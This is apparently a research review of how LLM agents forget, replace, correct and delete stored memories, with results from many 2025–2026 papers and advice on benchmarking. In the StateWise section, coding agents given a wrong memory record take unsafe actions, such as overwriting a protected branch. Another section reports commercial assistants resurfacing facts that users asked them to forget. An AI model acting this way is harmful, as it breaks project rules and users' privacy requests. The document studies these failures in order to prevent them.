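An agent may need to forget even when its memory has plenty of room. It can retrieve an old value of a fact instead of the current one, and it can copy mistakes from stored records into new work. But deletion is often the wrong remedy, because an outdated fact can still answer a question about the past, and deleting a false record doesn't supply the correct information.

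### How old values get in the way

When a context window contains twenty successive prices for the same product and a user asks for the latest, language models sometimes answer with an earlier one. *Unable to Forget* (2025) calls this proactive interference, the psychological term for old learning that disrupts the recall of something newer. After a few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest one, but after many updates they came from much further back, and some had never appeared in the text.

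*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared how much old information disrupts the recall of new information with how much new information disrupts the recall of old. Old information did more harm in all 39 models tested, whereas new information usually does more harm when people learn pairs of words. More than 97% of the models' wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty, so a user would have no reason to doubt them.

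Fixed eviction rules such as LRU don't detect contradictions of this kind, as the example with two records of Sarah's location showed.

### Marking a fact as replaced

Supersession deals with the contradiction directly. Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, describe a system called RD-Forget and illustrate it with a change of employer:

| Fact | Slot | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mira works at Acme | Mira, employer | Replaced by the next fact |
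| Mira works at Beryl | Mira, employer | Current |
| Beryl is in Lyon | Beryl, location | Current |

The first fact gives the wrong answer to "Where does Mira work?" and the right answer to "Where did Mira work before?" RD-Forget handles both questions as follows:

1. A language model, the curator, reads the stored history together with the question and writes out the facts that the answer needs.
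2. It gives each fact a slot, which consists of a subject, a relation and a scope. Two facts compete only if they have the same slot.
3. If the curator has identified a fact as outdated and a current fact has the same slot, a program marks the old one as superseded and links it to its replacement.
4. The program leaves superseded facts out, unless the question concerns the past or asks how something has changed.
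5. It selects facts with a total length of at most 2,048 tokens, and the model answers from this view alone.

Slots also protect old facts that are still true. To say which city Mira works in, the agent needs to know that she now works for Beryl and where Beryl is located. It may have learned the location years before she changed jobs, so a rule that simply preferred recent facts could drop it.

RD-Forget never deletes anything from the archive. The 2,048-token limit applies only to the view, so the system controls which facts the agent uses, not how much it stores. The curator also rereads the stored history for each question, which doesn't count toward the limit. At $8 per million tokens, reading a 122,000-token history costs about a dollar per question, before any discount for cached text.

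Li and Li tested several versions with GPT-5.6-Luna on three sets of questions: 86 about a LoCoMo conversation, 78 from LongMemEval about facts that changed, and 100 that require combining several facts from a list with revisions.

| Version | LoCoMo | LongMemEval updates | Revised facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 91.9% | 93.6% | 74.0% |
| Forgetting switched off | 68.6% | 60.3% | 51.0% |
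| Curator doesn't see the question | 77.9% | 82.1% | 56.0% |
| No shared slots | 86.0% | 89.7% | 64.0% |
| Superseded facts can't return | 88.4% | 91.0% | 65.0% |

Turning off forgetting lowered scores the most on all three sets. The full system's scores differed by up to three points between two runs, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. The last row is also a weak test of historical questions, because most questions in two of the three sets are about current values. The program also used the benchmarks' question-type labels to recognize historical questions, and a real user wouldn't supply those labels.

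The third row is the most relevant to an agent that must delete information before it knows the question. Accuracy fell by 12 to 18 points when the curator had to prepare a general memory in advance, even though a later step could still use the question to choose among the prepared facts.

The large drop without forgetting should also be interpreted with care, because that version kept outdated facts in the view with the label "active". The answering model therefore received two employers for Mira, both apparently current, which is worse than leaving the old fact in a dated conversation. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) used the same 78 LongMemEval questions but put the relevant sessions, about two per question, into the context window unchanged. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly with no forgetting. The models and grading differed, but the comparison suggests that a capable model can handle one or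 two updates in their original context. It needs more help when there are many updates, or when the agent has extracted the facts and lost the clues to their order.

Marking a fact as superseded may not be enough, either. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared a store that kept explicit versions of each fact with one that kept each fact's history in ordinary prose. The agent answered 79 of 81 questions correctly with the prose and 72 with the versions, because the model could still see the replaced values in the versioned store. A program should therefore hide superseded facts from the model when it answers questions about the present, as RD-Forget does.

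### Two kinds of time, and changes nobody mentions

Suppose Mira left Acme for Beryl on 1 May but didn't tell her assistant until 10 June. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) describes a store that records both when a fact was true (valid time) and when the store recorded it (transaction time). The agent can then answer that Mira worked at Beryl on 20 May, and can also explain that it sent a letter to Acme that day because Acme was still the employer on record. An update closes the old version of a record and adds a new one, and a deletion only closes a version, so nothing is physically erased.

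*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) also retires facts instead of deleting them. An earlier design merged nearly identical facts as soon as they arrived, which lost details that later questions needed. Its accuracy fell below that of ordinary text search, to 13% on dialogue recall. The later design merges nothing and replaces a fact only when a new one contradicts it.

Slots can't catch every outdated fact. If Mira moves from Paris to Lyon, the record of her gym in Paris is probably out of date, but the two facts have different slots and nobody has mentioned the gym. *STALE* (2026), a test with 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions, found that such knock-on changes were especially hard for models. Questions worded as if the old fact were still true, such as "Which tram should I take to my gym in Paris?", also easily misled models. Even when a model recognized that a memory was outdated,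 it did not always use the new information.

Replacing outdated facts is harder still when the agent has no archive and must overwrite its own notes. Patel had agents keep notes of at most 300 characters and rewrite them after each session. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 92% with the full text but 77% with only its notes. With GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, accuracy on 25 questions fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about 2 sessions to 48. It stayed at 28% when the model had 24 times as much room for notes.

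Patel treats this as a failure to keep facts current, but many of the errors look like ordinary forgetting. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 said it had no information about her rather than giving her old address. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on invented histories raised its score from 7 to 13 correct answers out of 78, but this was a single training run.

### How agents copy their mistakes

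Many agents store each finished task with its solution and retrieve similar ones as examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's solution resembles the stored solution. This helps when the stored solution is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake and store the result as another bad example.

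They tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The first wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about hospital records, the second predicted a car's path in 2,000 traffic situations, and the third identified the type of attack in 1,200 samples of network traffic. The table shows the share of successful results, with the number of records at the end in brackets:

| What the agent keeps | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
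| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the initial examples | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Results that a language model approves | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Only good results | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Good results, minus rarely retrieved records | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
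| Good results, minus records that led to poor results | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Good results, with both kinds of deletion | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Storing every new record was worse than storing none, and the difference was clear for the first two agents. Being strict about which records to store made the largest difference in those two agents' tasks. Deleting rarely retrieved records then cut the memory by 60% to 83% and changed the success rate by at most 1.5 points.

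The deletion rule most useful for accuracy removed a record if the agent had retrieved it several times and the tasks that used it had gone badly on average. The rule can remove correct records, because some stored tasks look similar to a new one but need a different solution, which makes them poor examples.

"Good" here means close enough to the known correct answer, which an agent in ordinary use doesn't have. When a language model judged the results instead, deleting records based on their results lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the model's judgments also led to the deletion of useful records. An agent that can't reliably check its results should therefore be cautious about deleting records this way. Deleting rarely retrieved records is less risky.

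Mistakes can also survive in the lessons an agent draws from its work. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which a wrong rule leads to wrong actions, the agent stores a log of those actions, and it later derives a new rule with the same mistake from that log. Deleting the first rule doesn't change the log or any rules already derived from it.

Their remedy is to keep the logs, write fresh guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. They tested this on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, all simulated in text, with three newer models. Average success with this method was 59.9%, compared with 53.5% when the agent retrieved only logs and 49.3% when it stored both logs and rules. In a direct comparison on household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it stored it.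 For a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

This supports discarding the rules, but it is weaker evidence for the cycle. In most settings, rules with a suspect ancestor were more often suspect themselves, but hard tasks could be the reason both were suspect. The immediate effect of a wrong rule may also be small. On 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with wrong ones, so it completed only one fewer task with wrong rules than with none.

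Keeping original evidence limits the damage from a wrong record. *MemDoctor* (2026) inserted false values into the memories of agents that work with text and images. By the end of the dialogue, 80% of the false values remained, and the agents quoted them in 97% of their wrong answers. False values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the memory held no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or images supported the right answer.

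### Deleting a wrong record or correcting it

Deleting a wrong record, without replacing it, is sometimes enough to improve an agent's performance. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a game-playing agent had written in its notes that it must throw blocks to build a tower, when it could place them. After the experimenters erased this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. It presumably found the better method by trial and error, which was easy and safe in the game.

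A coding agent may not be able to experiment so freely. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-sol 150 coding tasks and changed one record in its memory. For example, the record might list a code branch as unprotected when the project's rules forbid overwriting it.

| The record is | Correct and safe result | Unsafe action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
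| Deleted | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong at first, then checked and corrected | 93.3% | 0% |

Deletion prevented most of the unsafe actions but left the agent without information it needed for the task. The StateWise program corrects records instead. It first changes or removes one record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the plan changes, the program checks that record with read-only commands or, when the record concerns the developer's wishes, asks the developer. It then stores the corrected value and keeps the old one as history.

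Not all of the gain from the first row to the last comes from the correction, because StateWise also checks the new plan and can ask questions. But the correction had a lasting effect. In sequences of four tasks, the agent completed 92.7% of the later tasks after a single repair, compared with 1.0% when the wrong record stayed. Only telling the agent to look at the current state of the project was much less effective, with 42.0% correct results in a similar set of tasks.

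### When hiding a record is not enough

Superseded records take up space. Keeping three old locations for each of the 18 moving objects in RoomKG would fill 54 of its 128 places, even though every question in RoomKG is about the present. An agent with a hard storage limit may therefore have to overwrite old values, while one with plenty of disk space can keep them. Suppressing an old value has the advantage that the agent can restore it, for instance if a reported change of employer turns out to be a misunderstanding.

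Privacy is the strongest reason to actually delete records. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey, notes that most systems "forget" by lowering a record's priority or editing one copy of it. The information is still there, so this doesn't satisfy a request to erase it. Alqithami's privacy measure counts an ignored deletion request as a violation, but even an agent that deletes the message it was asked to delete may keep the information elsewhere.

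*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows that information can remain in commercial assistants after a user tries to delete it. ChatGPT brought up a fact that the user had just asked it to forget. Copilot reused a fact that was gone from its list of saved memories but remained in the chat history. In Gemini, deleting the messages that mentioned Paris left replies that still made the user's location clear.

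A short context window doesn't solve the problem. Even if the model sees only the last five messages, a reply that mentions Paris can keep that fact in context after the original message has dropped out, and later replies can repeat it. Ohrimenko therefore records which messages were in context for each reply. When the system deletes a message, it also deletes every reply written with that message in context, then every reply written with any of those replies in context, and so on.

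*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) applies the same principle to encrypted storage. Its system, Linera, derives the key for each summary or extracted fact from the keys of all the input the model had when generating it. Destroying a message's key makes that message and everything derived from it unreadable, even in old backups.

A test of Linera used LoCoMo conversations with planted secrets, such as door codes, and Qwen2.5-7B wrote the memories. After ordinary deletion, an attacker with all the files and current keys could recover 70 of 71 deleted secrets. When every record had its own independent key, the attacker still recovered 67, mostly because the model had copied them into other records. With Linera, the attacker recovered none.

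The price is that the system also erases many harmless memories. If a memory depends on f messages and users delete a random share p of all messages, it survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

If each message has a 1% chance of being deleted, a memory written from 4 messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one written from 130 messages has a 27% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the memories when the model summarized whole sessions and 3.8% when it worked on four messages at a time. An agent that may have to honour deletion requests should therefore write its memories from small pieces of text. It can also rewrite lost summaries from the remaining messages, which takes one model call per affected session.

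### When a memory budget shrinks and recovers

Deletion is also hard to reverse when more memory becomes available. A cloud provider may reduce an agent's storage while demand is high and restore it later. Wu and Huang (2026), in *CrystalMem*, simulated this by cutting an agent's memory budget in stages from 100% of its bytes to 25% and then restoring it. With the full budget restored, four common kinds of memory reached only 71% to 89% of their earlier scores. Wu and Huang call this effect memory hysteresis.

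They also prove a minimum loss for any policy that either keeps a record whole or deletes it:

expected loss ≥ Σ u × (1 − p)

The sum is over the deleted records, where u is what a record would have added to the final score and p is an upper limit on the chance that the agent observes the same information again. If an agent deletes ten records worth half a point each, and has at most a 20% chance of observing each one's information again, it loses at least 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4 points on average. The proof assumes that no deleted record was harmful, so it doesn't apply to outdated or false records whose removal improves the score.

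CrystalMem shortens records before it deletes any. Each record is in one of four states: full, compressed, a skeleton or a trace. When space runs low, the program shortens the records where the lost usefulness and the work of rebuilding them later, taken together, are smallest per byte saved. It also saves the names, outcomes and key phrases that a faithful reconstruction must contain. When more space becomes available, a language model rebuilds the most valuable records from what is left, and the program accepts only versions that are consistent with the saved details.

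The table shows average scores over seven sets of tasks, with Qwen2.5-7B as the model:

| Memory | Score after recovery (0–100) | Points lost in the cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limit at any time | 58.8 | – |
| CrystalMem | 57.4 | 0.5 |
| Reversible compression without a schedule (R3Mem) | 52.8 | 5.2 |
| Most valuable records kept whole (CURATOR) | 51.3 | 6.6 |
| Compression in steps, never reversed | 47.7 | 10.1 |
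| LRU | 40.5 | 17.6 |

Larger models had the same problem. With Qwen2.5-72B, CrystalMem still scored 7.9 points more than CURATOR on three of the task sets.

Rebuilding records used 7.3% as many tokens as the agent's normal work. When Wu and Huang allowed no tokens for rebuilding, CrystalMem lost 6.5 points, about as much as CURATOR. A bad reconstruction is itself a wrong record, so rebuilt records need checking. The check rejected 27.5% of the records rebuilt from traces, and without it the final score was 2.8 points lower. Even a good reconstruction can't recover an access token or a door code that the shortened version left out.

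All of these methods had the same byte limit. If the agent can move records to cheaper storage during the shortage, it can copy the originals back afterwards.

### Choosing between deletion, replacement and an archive

An agent, or its developer, can decide what to do with a record by asking these questions in order:

1. Does the information have to disappear, for instance because the user has asked for it? If so, delete the record, its copies and everything the agent derived from it.
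2. Is the record false? If the truth is easy to check, store the correction and hide the false version. Otherwise delete the record, look for other records that the agent based on it, and note what is now unknown.
3. Was it true until a newer value replaced it? Mark it as replaced and link it to the new value. If storage is tight and nobody asks about the past, overwrite it.
4. Is it still true but rarely useful? Move it to an archive. If there is no room for one, shorten the record before considering deletion, unless it contains an exact string that the agent may need.

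Each choice can go wrong in recognizable ways:

| Choice | Sign of trouble | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete | The information turns up again in an answer or a new record | A summary, log or backup still contains it |
| Delete | The agent stops or guesses in tasks it used to complete | The record needed correction, not deletion |
| Mark as replaced | Answers about the present contain the old value | The agent didn't recognize that the new fact replaces the old one, or the model can still see the old one |
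| Mark as replaced | A fact that is still true no longer appears in answers | The slot is too broad, so an unrelated update replaced the fact |
| Archive | The agent says it doesn't know something that is in the archive | The search doesn't find the record |
| Archive | The cost per question keeps rising | The agent rereads too much of the archive each time |

Replacement can also go wrong for questions about the past. RD-Forget matches slots by exact wording, ignoring only capitalization and surrounding spaces. Suppose the curator identifies Mira's job at Acme as outdated but writes "workplace" in its slot and "employer" in the slot for Beryl. The program then finds no replacement for the Acme record and leaves it out of the view. The original is still in the archive, but the model can't use it for that answer, even if the question is about Mira's earlier jobs.

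## Testing a forgetting policy

An agent can get a question wrong because it has deleted the fact it needs, or because it still has the fact but selects something else. Accuracy alone doesn't show which happened, so a test of forgetting policies has to measure the two kinds of error separately. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (Huang, 2026) describes a small experiment designed to do this. Huang built it after finding that an earlier version had let some methods search facts that others had deleted.

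### Crossing retention with selection

In each of 300 runs, an agent receives 10 facts one at a time and then 2 questions. Each fact is a name followed by a value, and each question asks for the value for one name. Three of the facts are distractors, which no question is about.

The agent usually has room for K = 5 facts. Huang compared five retention rules, none of which can see the questions:

- Keep everything, ignoring the limit.
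- Keep the newest facts.
- Admit each fact with a probability of 50%, and delete the oldest when memory is full.
- Delete the fact whose words have been rarest so far.
- Admit only facts that aren't distractors. This rule reads the experimenter's own labels, so no real agent could use it.

When a question arrives, a selection rule picks three of the retained facts. It picks them at random, by age, by the words they share with the question, or by the similarity of their embeddings. A fifth, perfect rule always picks the needed fact if the agent still has it. Huang tried all 25 combinations on the same runs and measured recall, the percentage of questions for which the needed fact was among the three:

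| What the agent keeps | Random selection | Newest three | Shared words, embeddings or perfect selection | Needed facts retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 31.5 | 31.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Newest facts | 27.0 | 31.3 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| Randomly admitted facts | 27.8 | 30.8 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| Facts with common words | 26.8 | 30.2 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| Only facts that aren't distractors | 43.7 | 41.2 | 70.3 | 70.3 |

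No selection rule can achieve higher recall than the last column shows, because it can only pick from what the agent still has. When the agent keeps the newest 5 of 10 facts, recall can't exceed 46.8%. Word matching already reaches that limit, so embeddings and even perfect selection don't improve recall. All 319 misses in that condition were facts the agent had deleted.

### Recall by capacity and by age

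The ceiling rises with capacity. With selection by shared words, recall was:

| What the agent keeps | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newest facts | 22.7 | 31.3 | 46.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Randomly admitted facts | 21.7 | 30.8 | 46.8 | 53.0 | 53.0 |

An agent that keeps the newest K of 10 facts should hold the needed one K/10 of the time, and the first row differs from this only by chance. With K = 2 or 3, all selection rules gave the same result because the agent could use every fact it had stored. Random admission stays at 53% however large the memory is, since it rejects about half of the facts even when there is room.

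At K = 5, keeping the newest facts and admitting facts at random have the same average, but they lose different facts:

| Facts that arrived after the needed one | Newest facts | Randomly admitted facts | Facts with common words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2 | 100% | 52.1% | 93.1% |
| 3–5 | 58.5% | 57.2% | 45.3% |
| 6–9 | 0% | 36.4% | 11.1% |

An assistant whose users mostly ask about recent events should keep the newest facts. One that must sometimes recall an allergy mentioned long ago would do better with random admission, although average recall in this test does not favor either policy.

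### How a 68.7-point lead arose

In the earlier version of the experiment, the strongest methods searched the complete history while the weakest saw only a limited memory. In the new grid, an agent that keeps everything and selects by shared words has a recall of 100%, while one that keeps five facts and selects the newest three has 31.3%. Crediting the 68.7-point gap to better selection alone would be misleading, because the agents also differ in how much they keep.

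| | Selects the newest three | Selects by shared words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the newest five | 31.3 | 46.8 |
| Keeps everything | 31.3 | 100 |

When both agents keep five facts, selecting by shared words adds only 15.5 points. The other 53.2 points come from access to facts the rival had deleted.

This split depends on which change comes first. If the weaker agent first gets access to everything but still selects the newest three, it gains nothing, and the change in selection then adds all 68.7 points. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* about a memory and the model that reads it. Each may be useless without the other, so any division of credit between them is a convention. Huang's order makes sense for an agent with a hard limit, which can improve its selection but can't recover deleted facts. Giving all four numbers is the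 safest way to report such a result.

### From recall to correct answers

Recall is useful only if it predicts whether the agent answers correctly. Huang checked this with FLAN-T5-large, a small language model from 2022, on 300 of the questions:

| What the model receives | Needed fact included | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No facts | 0% | 0% |
| Newest three of five facts | 30.7% | 23.3% |
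| Three of five facts, by shared words | 47.3% | 36.3% |
| All ten facts | 100% | 73.7% |
| Only the needed fact | 100% | 74.7% |

When the model received the needed fact, it answered correctly 71% to 75% of the time, so accuracy rose almost in proportion to recall. Huang reports that missing facts caused five in six failures of the agent in the third row, but this count includes five questions that the model answered correctly without the fact. Excluding those, the fact was missing for 153 of 191 wrong answers, or four in five. A stronger model would presumably make fewer mistakes when it had the fact, so missing facts would account for a larger share of its failures.

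Huang repeated the experiment with real text from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each run had ten sentences, some from the paragraph with the answer and the rest from unrelated paragraphs. Again, no selection rule scored higher than the share of needed sentences still in memory. But selecting by embeddings now did better than selecting by shared words, by 6.0 points when all ten sentences were in memory and by 1.7 points when only the newest five were. Their equal scores in the first experiment therefore came from its artificial wording.

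The best retention rule changed too. Keeping sentences with common words retained 65.3% of the needed ones, compared with 53.3% for keeping the newest. This is probably because sentences from the same paragraph share words that those from unrelated paragraphs don't. An agent in ordinary use may not have such an easy way to tell what matters.

The runs are tiny, and each question needs only one fact. If a question needed two of the ten facts, both chosen at random, an agent that keeps five would have both only 5/10 × 4/9 = 22% of the time. The test also measures a fact's age by the number of later facts, not by days or sessions. The agent stores facts whole, but an agent that consolidates its memories can answer from a general fact after deleting the event. The consolidating agent's ceiling depends on the information it retains, which is harder to count.

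### Gains that came from the test itself

Huang found two other faults in the earlier version. Its questions didn't name the fact they asked about, and its distractors all began with the same marker. To test the effect of these faults, Huang ran the grid again with questions that didn't name the fact. Selection by shared words then did no better than picking the newest three. When Huang also put the marker back on the distractors, recall for selection by shared words rose by 9.8 points with everything in memory and by 9.0 points with five facts. Recall rose only because the extra word made the distractors less similar to the question.

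Embeddings produced a false gain without any marker. On the same empty questions, which name nothing, they reached 42.0%, compared with 31.5% for random selection. They never selected a distractor, because the distractors' names came from a different vocabulary. Picking three of the seven remaining facts at random gives 3/7, or 42.9%, which explains the result. Testing with empty questions can catch such faults, because any advantage over random selection must come from something other than the question.

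### A procedure for comparing forgetting policies

1. Fix what counts toward capacity. This should include everything that lasts from one step to the next and can affect an answer, such as notes, summaries and any searchable archive. Measure the limit in one unit and enforce it. *BudgetBench* (2026), for example, sets limits of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and records every violation. In the earlier AppWorld comparison, learned eviction had up to 2,048 more tokens than the recency policy, and RD-Forget's limit didn't cover its archive.

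2. Confirm that the limit matters. Count the evictions, and run the same agent without a limit. If it does no better, the test can't rank eviction rules. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that a memory of 50 records worked as well as an unlimited one. A trained retention rule had no reliable advantage over simple cache rules there, as long as the stored records were sound.

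3. Include simple rivals. At the same capacity, test an agent that keeps the newest items and one that keeps a random sample. Also test one with no memory, to find out how many questions the language model can answer from general knowledge or by guessing.

4. Keep everything else the same, including the language model, the search method and the instructions. Wang (2026), in *MemDelta*, compared Mem0, a commercial memory system, with plain text search on 88 questions. Mem0 answered 72.7% correctly and the search 61.4%. When Wang replaced only the model that computes the search's embeddings, the search rose to 73.9% and overtook Mem0.

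5. Report retention, selection and answer accuracy separately. For each question, record whether the needed fact was still in memory, whether the agent selected it, and whether the answer was right.

6. Plot accuracy against capacity and against the age of the needed fact. Include a capacity large enough to hold everything. Keep the length of the runs fixed, since average accuracy depends heavily on it.

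7. Vary the order of the questions. Under LRU and LFU, answering a question changes which facts the agent deletes later, and a trained policy may learn a fixed order by heart. Give every policy the same set of runs, and calculate the uncertainty from differences between runs, because questions within a run share the same memory.

Measuring retention is harder when a system rewrites what it stores. In *Memory Tax*, He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) had two language models look for the records that contained the evidence for each question, and people settled disagreements between the models. Across eight memory systems tested on LongMemEval, 92% to 100% of the needed passages had at least one matching record. One of them, MAGMA, had a record for every needed passage but answered 68.2% of the questions correctly with Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 81.4% for plain search of the original text. When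 He and colleagues gave the model the right records directly, it did nearly as well as with the original passages, so MAGMA's main problem was selecting which records to use.

This is the reverse of Huang's result, where every miss happened because the agent had deleted the memory it needed. The systems in He and colleagues' test were not held to a common capacity limit, and most of them kept nearly everything. Improving the search would help MAGMA but not Huang's agent, and a single accuracy figure for each would not show this difference.

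### An unfair budget comparison

Wang also had GPT-4o-mini keep a scratchpad of at most 4,096 tokens and update it after each conversation session. The scratchpad scored 42%, while plain search scored 47.2%. Wang concludes that an agent's own notes do worse than basic retrieval.

The two figures cover different questions, because the scratchpad answered only the first 100 of the 500. Seventy of those concern something the user said in a single session, and for these the results of both methods are available:

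| Method | Text it can draw on | Text the model reads | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scratchpad | Up to 4,096 tokens | Up to 4,096 tokens | 58.6% |
| Plain search | The full history, about 115,000 tokens | About 5,000 tokens | 75.7% |
| Random passages | About 5,000 tokens | About 5,000 tokens | 5.7% |

The search has two advantages over the scratchpad, even though both methods show the model a similar amount of text. It can draw on about 28 times as much stored text, and it selects what to show based on the question, which isn't yet available when the scratchpad's contents are chosen.

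The last row is a fairer comparison. Wang drew the random passages from the full history without using the question, so they are equivalent to what an agent with random eviction and a capacity of about 5,000 tokens would have left. The scratchpad answered ten times as many questions at a similar capacity. However, it answered only 1 of the 30 questions that combine several sessions, and writing it took about 250 model calls per history.

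The comparison with plain search is still useful to a developer who can store the whole history and wants to know whether notes are worth writing. An agent that really has room for only 4,096 tokens can't keep the full history to search.

### What the conversation benchmarks measure

The best-known memory benchmarks impose no capacity limit of their own, but a tester can add one. Lin and colleagues had a language model write notes of at most 4,096 bytes about each history in LoCoMo and in LongMemEval-S, the shorter version of LongMemEval, before it saw any questions. GPT-4.1-mini then answered with different kinds of access. Scores run from 0 to 1:

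| What the model can use | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.225 | 0.098 |
| The notes | 0.446 | 0.450 |
| Up to 4,096 bytes found by searching the history | 0.556 | 0.418 |
| Notes and search | 0.590 | 0.642 |
| The full history | 0.538 | 0.662 |

Only the second row shows what an agent with 4,096 bytes of storage can do. Adding search raised the score by 0.144 on LoCoMo and 0.192 on LongMemEval-S, so a system that keeps an archive can appear to have much better notes than it does.

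LoCoMo is now too short to test the capacity of a large context window. Its ten conversations average about 16,000 tokens, according to *The Sleeping Agent* (2026), less than 2% of a million-token window. The benchmark also rewards forgetting in one category of questions, where the correct response is that the information is not available. An agent that had deleted everything and always declined to answer would get full marks on this category, which has 446 of the 1,986 questions. That is 22.5% of the total, about the same as the no-memory score in the table. *The Sleeping Agent* excludes the category for this reason.

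The other 1,540 questions have problems too. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found 99 wrong answers in the official key, which would limit a perfect agent to about 93.6%. penfieldlabs also wrote deliberately wrong answers on the right topic, and the language model that often grades LoCoMo accepted 63% of them. It caught most wrong names and dates but accepted vague answers, so an agent that had kept the topic and lost the details could still score well. Mem0's developers report 92.5% in *AI memory benchmarks in 2026* (Mem0, 2026), and DeMem reached 92.0%. This close to the limit, a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one agent remembers better than another.

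LongMemEval-S has longer histories, of about 115,000 tokens, but these also fit into current context windows. He and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort on 100 of its 500 questions:

| What the model can use | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| No history | 17.6% |
| Full history | 84.0% |
| Plain search, up to two rounds | 90.0% |
| Eleven memory systems | 63.0% to 84.0% |
| Only the passages with the answer | 92.8% |

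Plain search beat all eleven memory systems and scored nearly as well as giving the model exactly the right passages. The best memory systems only matched the score from giving it the full history. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) found a similar result with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 65.6% with the best memory system and 66.6% with the full history. LongMemEval-S can thus show whether a system finds and combines details, but a high score, such as the 94.4% Mem0 reports for its own product, doesn't mean that the system forgets well.

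Each history in LongMemEval-S also has only one question, so an eviction rule that learns from past questions, such as LFU, has nothing to learn from. Taking notes also appears to use many tokens, because the agent reads the entire history to answer a single question. In LoCoMo, where each conversation has about 200 questions, writing notes used only about 158 input tokens per question in Lin and colleagues' test.

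Benchmarks with longer histories put more pressure on memory. LongMemEval has a version with about 1.5 million tokens per history, and BEAM goes up to 10 million. Mem0 reports 64.1% on BEAM with a million tokens and 48.6% with 10 million. These scores don't show whether the missing facts were gone from storage or the search failed to find them.

In *MemBench*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure capacity directly, defining it as the amount of text at which accuracy drops sharply. They mixed unrelated news into conversations and tested seven kinds of memory with Qwen2.5-7B. When the conversations grew from about 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, accuracy on facts fell from 63.9% to 42.2% for an agent that kept only recent text, but rose from 69.2% to 83.3% for one that searched everything.

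Adding irrelevant text shouldn't make questions easier, so the increase in scores may come from using different samples for the two lengths, of 360 and 90 questions. A sharp drop in scores can also have several causes. The model may have lost the fact, failed to find it or become distracted by the news. Some memories have no sharp drop, as with the linear-attention models that forget gradually. MemBench can measure how much text a whole system handles before it gets worse, but it doesn't separate the memory's capacity from the model's ability to use it.

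MemoryAgentBench, introduced in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025), comes closer to the situation of an agent with limited memory. Each agent receives a text of 103,000 to 1.44 million tokens in pieces, then answers many questions about it. Agents that rely on their context window drop the oldest pieces when it is full, which is FIFO eviction with a capacity in tokens. On questions that combine several documents, where the text averaged 421,000 tokens, GPT-4o-mini scored 43% with a 128,000-token window and GPT-4.1-mini scored 66% with a million-token window. The larger window probably helped, but the two models also differ in other ways.

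One part of MemoryAgentBench is meant to test "selective forgetting". The agent reads a numbered list of facts in which later facts replace earlier ones, and must answer from the newest. For *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) wrote a simple program that keeps the latest value of each fact and looks up the answer. It answered 80.25% of the 800 questions correctly, compared with 75.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This part therefore mostly tests supersession, or tracking which facts have been replaced, rather than choosing what to forget.

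For 67 of the questions, the official answer relies on a fact that the list later replaces. In one case, the list first gives New Delhi as the capital of India and later gives Grosseto, but the official answer is New Delhi. An agent that correctly forgot the old value gets no credit, while one that forgot the whole list could get the official answer from general knowledge. *CMI-Mem* (2026) warns of this second problem, since the language model may override what it retrieves from memory.

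MemoryAgentBench could still test capacity directly. A tester could run the same model with its window capped at, say, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, and record for each question whether the needed passage was still in the window. The baseline would be a model with a window large enough to hold the whole text, so that nothing is evicted.
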